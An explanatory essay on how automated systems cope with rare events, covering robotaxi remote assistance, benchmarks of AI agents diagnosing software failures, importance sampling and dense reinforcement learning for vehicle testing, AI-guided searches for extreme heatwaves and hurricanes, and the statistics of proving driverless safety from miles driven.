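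Remote assistance avoids part of the problem that Bainbridge described. Nobody has to watch one car for hours, and because 70 people share the odd events of 3,000 cars, each gets about 43 times as much practice as someone responsible for a single car. Waymo's assistants also train on recordings of real events and requalify every six months. But each request still shows them an unfamiliar scene that they have to understand within seconds. Pooling also gives them little practice with events that affect the whole fleet at once, since such events are as rare for the fleet as for a single car.

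### Can software do the repairs?

If people are too few and too slow, the repairs could be automated too. Operators of large computer systems have done this for years with fixed rules. For example, a monitor restarts a program that stops responding, or restores the previous version when a new one causes errors. Like the scripts of the 1970s, these rules work for failures that someone has foreseen. Engineers on call handle the rest, and companies now hope language-model agents can take over some of that work.

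The first step in recovery is usually to find the cause. In *OpenRCA*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models could do this for 335 failures from three business software systems. The models received a description of each problem and had to work out which component had failed, when and why, using logs and measurements that totalled 68 gigabytes. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools built for the task, solved 11.3% of the cases. In *ITBench* (2025), Jha, Arora and colleagues also asked agents to fix the faults they found in running test systems, and the agents resolved fewer than 14% of these incidents.

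Both results come from models released in 2024. Current models are much better at long software tasks, so they would probably score far higher. The tests still show what makes the job hard. One failed component often causes errors in dozens of others, so the most prominent alarm may be far from the cause. Engineers also tend to fix recurring faults permanently, so the failures that reach an agent, like those that reached Bainbridge's operator, are disproportionately new.

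However, a system can sometimes be restored before anyone knows why it failed. If it fails right after an update, going back to the old version may be enough. Many actions in a computer system are reversible, so the agents in *STRATUS* (2025) undo a repair that has made things worse and then try another. On the repair tasks in ITBench and a similar test, they succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents. Suppose a single attempt works 30% of the time. If failed attempts leave no trace and all attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Real attempts by the same model are likely to share mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

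The simulated lunar rover likewise had more freedom with steps it could undo. Repair is therefore easier to automate for software than for a car at an intersection, which can't undo driving past a school bus.

Automated repair can also fail along with the system it is supposed to restore. In October 2021 a faulty command cut Facebook's data centres off from the internet and disabled many of the internal tools its engineers would have used to investigate, so staff had to go to the data centres in person. The San Francisco blackout also cut power at some of Waymo's facilities, so the company began calling cars back at about 3 p.m., two hours before the surge in requests. Smith points out that if the outage had also taken down the mobile networks, the cars could not have received remote help from either people or software.

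## Can a system be prepared for rare events before they happen?

Waymo could have simulated a citywide blackout before one happened. Engineers can also give the few recorded cases of an event more weight in training, steer a simulation towards the event, or build in physical laws that hold in unusual conditions. All these methods require knowing something about the event in advance.

### Making more of the recorded cases

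If the records contain a few examples of a rare event, engineers can copy them (oversampling), discard ordinary examples (undersampling) or count errors on the rare examples more heavily (reweighting). Bai and colleagues list the drawbacks. With oversampling, a program trained a thousand times on the same four photographs of mattresses may memorize those four mattresses. Undersampling wastes data, since balancing 100 crashes against a million uneventful drives means keeping only 100 of the drives. Reweighting often causes many false alarms.

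Changing the proportions of the training data can cause false alarms because it changes the probabilities a program learns. Suppose 1 situation in 10,000 leads to a crash, and engineers balance the data so that half do. If the program then gives a situation a 90% chance of a crash, the odds are 9 to 1 in the balanced data, where crashes and uneventful situations are equally common. On the road, uneventful situations are 9,999 times as common as crashes, so the odds are 9 to 9,999, or a chance of about 0.09%. Engineers who know the true proportions can correct for this.

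### Sampling an event deliberately

Importance sampling applies a similar correction to simulations. Engineers make dangerous events more common in the simulator, then weight each result by the likelihood ratio, which *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) writes as

L = dp / dp̃

Here p is the probability of what happened in the run under real conditions, and p̃ is its probability in the altered simulator.

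Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a car on 1 trip in 1,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in 10% of those cases. The car never crashes otherwise, so the true crash rate is 1 in 10,000. If engineers make a pedestrian step out in half of the runs, each of those runs gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002.

| Per 1,000 runs | Ordinary simulation | Pedestrian in half the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected runs with a pedestrian | 1 | 500 |
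| Expected crashes | 0.1 | 50 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.002 |
| Average estimate of the crash rate | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Typical error of the estimate | 0.00032 | 0.000014 |

The estimate stays unbiased because the altered probability cancels out. If f(x) is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the average weighted result is

Σ p̃(x) × [p(x) / p̃(x)] × f(x) = Σ p(x) × f(x)

which is the true crash rate. The error is much smaller because 50 crashes reveal more than an expected 0.1. Ordinary simulation would need about 526,000 runs to be as precise.

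The calculation can go wrong in two ways. First, it depends on the assumed frequency of pedestrians stepping out. If they really step out on 1 trip in 500, the estimate is half the true rate, and adding more runs won't correct it. Second, the cancellation works only if the simulator can produce every event that leads to a crash. If cyclists also cause crashes but the simulator has no cyclists, the estimate will omit those crashes, whatever weights the engineers use.

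### Training on the dangerous moments

Importance sampling becomes harder to use in busy traffic. Liu and Feng note that the variance of its estimates can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most such tests covered short scenes with few moving objects. Suppose a scene contains 100 decisions by other drivers, each with a 10% chance of hard braking, and the simulator doubles that chance every time. A run's weight is the product of 100 ratios, and the average squared weight is about 430, compared with 1 in an unaltered simulation. With 200 decisions, it is about 184,000. A few runs with very large weights can then dominate the estimate. If the simulator changes the odds at only five dangerous moments, the average squared weight is 1.35.

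The simulator therefore needs a way to choose which moments to change and how. Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues trained neural networks to do this by controlling the virtual traffic around the car under test. They used a method called dense reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error and gets a reward for a good outcome. The dense version removes the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected and joins up the critical moments that remain, such as another driver running a red light. If a simulated hour contains 36,000 decisions and only 20 affect whether there is a crash, the network learns from those 20.

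Leaving out ordinary moments introduces no bias if they contribute nothing to the learning signal on average, which is the assumption behind the curse of rarity. Engineers still have to identify the critical moments, even within crash recordings. Liu and Feng point out that much of a crash recording may also be uninformative, because nothing dangerous happens until another driver makes a bad move.

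The researchers tested the method with real cars on two tracks in Michigan, surrounded by virtual traffic. *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (University of Michigan, 2023) reports that the method can reduce the necessary test miles by 99.99%, so that one mile replaces 10,000, though the article's headline gives a factor of 1,000. Both figures refer to the speed of measuring a car's safety, not to any improvement in it. Feng expects the same approach to speed up training too. Bai and colleagues used a version of it to train their failure predictor, keeping only the episodes that ended in a failure.

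### Heatwaves without waiting for them

Climate researchers would normally have to simulate many thousands of summers to estimate the probability of a once-in-a-millennium heatwave. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, used an AI weather model to choose which simulations to continue.

Researchers started 400 runs of PlaSim, a relatively simple physics-based climate model, at the beginning of July. At regular intervals, an AI model forecast how hot each run would be at the start of August. A program copied the runs with hot forecasts, and the copies then drifted apart. It stopped some of the other runs. It also tracked each run's weight, which is the share of all summers the run represents. In a simplified version, a run that represents 1% of summers is split into four copies that represent 0.25% each. If two of the copies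 end in a heatwave, they add 0.5% to the estimated probability of a heatwave. The program can stop half of the runs with cooler forecasts at random if it doubles the weights of the other half.

For heatwaves in France and the US Midwest, the 400 guided runs gave accurate frequencies for events as rare as once in 50,000 years, when checked against 50,000 ordinary runs. Estimates from 400 ordinary runs were accurate only for events up to about as rare as once in 50 years. By most measures, the guided method was over 100 times as efficient for once-in-10,000-year events, but by one measure it was only ten times as efficient for the rarest French heatwaves.

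The AI model ranked PlaSim's runs well enough to guide the search, but it couldn't have replaced PlaSim, whose equations produced the weather. When Lancelin and colleagues ran the AI model 50,000 times by itself, it gave the wrong frequencies even for events that occur about once a decade. The heatwaves from PlaSim could also help train AI weather models, whose archives contain few extremes. The study didn't address how well these heatwaves match real ones.

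### Building in physical laws

PlaSim can produce a heatwave hotter than any on record because its equations aren't derived from past heatwaves. Engineers can give a learned system some of this advantage by combining it with known physical laws.

Suppose, for example, that a program has records of a car braking at 6 metres per second squared. The car stopped in 8.3 metres from 10 metres per second and in 33.3 metres from 20. A straight line through those points predicts 58 metres from 30 metres per second. But by the laws of motion, stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A program that uses this relationship and learns only the braking strength from the records correctly predicts 75 metres. On an icy road the relationship would still hold, but the learned braking strength would be wrong.

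NeuralGCM, a hybrid weather model, works on the same principle. It calculates the large-scale motion of the atmosphere from physical equations, and a neural network trained on ERA5 corrects for processes the equations leave out or can't resolve. Engineers can also run its calculations backwards to find how a small change in today's weather would affect a later forecast.

Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used this feature to turn ordinary hurricanes into extreme ones. A "gray swan" is a plausible extreme event that has not yet happened, whereas nobody knows of a "black swan" until it occurs. Their first case was Hurricane Fiona, which moved north across the Atlantic to Canada in 2022. They wanted to make it turn west and strike the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012.

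Researchers ran a two-day forecast of Hurricane Fiona, measured how far it was from the desired outcome, and changed the starting weather slightly to bring it closer. A penalty discouraged large changes. After 1,000 rounds, the altered Fiona turned west and its central pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. Most of the effect came from changes to the weather around the hurricane. The hurricane strengthened when it merged with a trough of low pressure. The method produced similar storms from four other hurricanes.

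This kind of search finds events that random sampling would miss. When Hakim and Agrawal made 1,000 random changes of similar size to the starting weather, none produced anything close to the altered storm. This also suggests that the storm is very unlikely, though the method can't measure how unlikely. The trough was about as cold as the coldest on record at nearby weather stations for that time of year. The storm's strength depends partly on the researchers' choice of penalty, since a penalty five times as large gave a pressure of 940 hPa. The strength is also uncertain because the version of NeuralGCM used for the search was too coarse to resolve a hurricane's core. In the unaltered forecast, Fiona's pressure was mostly between 985 and 990 hPa, while the real storm's was between 930 and 935.

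### Storms from a generator

StormGen, the rainstorm generator in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, learned how storms develop from 268 examples in southeast Texas and uses no physical equations. In a test on 96 withheld extreme storms, about a third of its versions of a typical storm came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and peak rainfall. That share didn't fall systematically as the storms became more severe, so the generator wasn't limited to the severity of the storms it learned from.

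But the storms StormGen generates are often too wet. It produced 64 versions of Hurricane Harvey from a single hour of rain. Their median rainfall over two Houston watersheds in the next 24 hours was 268 mm, compared with 168 mm in the reference data.

Its developers therefore recommend treating the storms as scenarios, not as extra years of records. An engineer can use them to test whether a drainage system would cope with a particular storm. But adding 1,000 generated storms to a ten-year record wouldn't show how often the worst of them occurs, because the generated storms aren't weighted to match real frequencies. Complete storms are useful for such tests because storms with the same total rainfall can produce very different peak flows. When the researchers scaled 39 rainfall patterns from 2015 to 2017 to the same total, the middle 80% of simulated peak flows ranged from about 4,100 to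 10,100 cubic metres per second.

### What if nobody thinks of the event?

A common objection is that designers can simulate only what they can imagine or generate. Hakim and Agrawal's search found an unexpected way to produce a storm like Sandy, but they first had to choose that kind of storm as the target.

Generated road scenes have the same limitation. Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *AUTHENTICATION*, kept a vehicle in a photograph unchanged while an image generator replaced its surroundings. They adjusted the generator to produce images that would cause an object-recognition program to fail. The program failed on 6.58% of the images, for example by missing the car or detecting an airplane that wasn't there. Nobody had predicted which images would cause these errors. But people had written the list of conditions, which included fog, snow, glare and dust storms but not flooded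 roads.

A search can also miss events that its simulator can produce. Lancelin and colleagues tried an older method of choosing runs, which favoured those already hot. It found almost no heatwaves rarer than once in 100 years, and its results falsely suggested that heatwaves could get no hotter. The hottest heatwaves often developed from runs that had not looked promising.

Supporters of simulation reply that it can combine familiar elements in ways nobody listed. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a traffic simulator in which other road users react to the car under test, so it can uncover different failures in different cars. Three independent mistakes that each have a 1 in 100 chance coincide, on average, once in a million runs. If the simulator raises each chance to 1 in 10, they coincide once in 1,000 runs, and weighting each of those runs by 0.001 recovers the original rate.

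Simulation could well have helped prevent the collision in May 2026, in which crossing traffic hid a police officer from a Waymo. Police signals and passing lorries are easy to include in a simulator. But if a simulator has no water on the road, engineers can't use it to find out that a car will drive into a flood.

Varied training may help a system handle events that nobody listed, if those events work like something in the training data. Strong cyclones in different oceans, for example, work in similar ways. But variety can also reduce accuracy. In Li and colleagues' tests, training classifiers on odd pictures made them less accurate on altered pictures of familiar objects.

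Engineers can avoid part of the problem by simulating a consequence instead of its cause. A robotaxi company could test what happens if a third of its cars ask for help within ten minutes. The test would apply to a blackout, an earthquake or a faulty software update, and nobody would have to predict which one will happen. It would still miss an event that also cut off the assistants, unless engineers simulated that too.

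### How many miles without a death?

Simulations would matter less if companies could establish safety by driving enough real miles. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how many miles that would take.

If the chance of a death in any one mile is p, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a given death rate with 95% confidence, a fleet has to drive so far without a death that this result would have only a 5% chance at that rate:

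(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For a very small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so

n ≈ 3 / p

If an event hasn't happened in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. In 2013, US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 3 / 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles without a death to show, with that confidence, that its rate was no higher. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time of their calculation, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

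Waymo had reached 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. At over 4 million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million in early July. But the rule of three applies only if nobody died, and Waymo's public summary doesn't report deaths separately from serious injuries. A fleet would need about 435 million miles to meet the same standard after one death, and about 578 million after two. The national death rate is also an imperfect benchmark, because it includes motorcycles, freeways and rural roads.

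Measuring a death rate precisely takes much longer than ruling out a high one. Estimating the rate to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths, and a fleet as safe as human drivers would have that many in 8.8 billion miles. At 4 million miles a week, that would take 42 years. A safer fleet would need even longer because it would have fewer deaths per mile.

Injuries are common enough to measure by driving. By the rule of three, a fleet would need only about 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that its rate is below 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Waymo's cars have been in some crashes that injured people, but 271 million miles of driving is ample to show that they have a lower injury rate than human drivers on similar streets.

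The rule also assumes that the risk per mile stays the same. Software updates can change that risk, as the August 2025 release did when it made Waymo's cars more likely to pass stopped school buses. So miles driven before an update are weaker evidence about the risk after it.

### Ordinary miles and an earthquake

Most of the mileage so far has been in ordinary traffic. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. We can learn a lot about everyday driving from such crashes, but little about disasters. Waymo notes that the cities in its data have no appreciable snowfall, so the 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving in snow.

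For a blackout or an earthquake, the number of events matters more than the number of miles. If a fleet has come through n independent events without a serious failure, the 95% upper limit on its chance of failing in the next one is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After a system has handled three rare events of one kind without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate in such events is still 63%. After 30, it is about 10%. If the system has never faced such an event, its record sets no limit, and another 100 million miles of ordinary driving wouldn't change that.

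The San Francisco blackout tested hundreds of Waymos at dark signals, but they all depended on the same remote assistants. The blackout was therefore closer to a single test of the remote assistance system than to hundreds.

To estimate the annual risk from an earthquake, a company has to multiply the chance of an earthquake that year by the chance that its system would fail in one. Seismologists can estimate the first from centuries of evidence, and simulations and drills can help estimate the second. Suppose a city has a 2% chance of a damaging earthquake each year, and simulations give a 40% chance that stalled cars would then block emergency vehicles. The annual risk is 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8%. If the simulations left out damaged mobile networks and the chance is really 80%, the risk is 1.6%, and the company couldn't discover the mistake from its fleet's everyday driving record.
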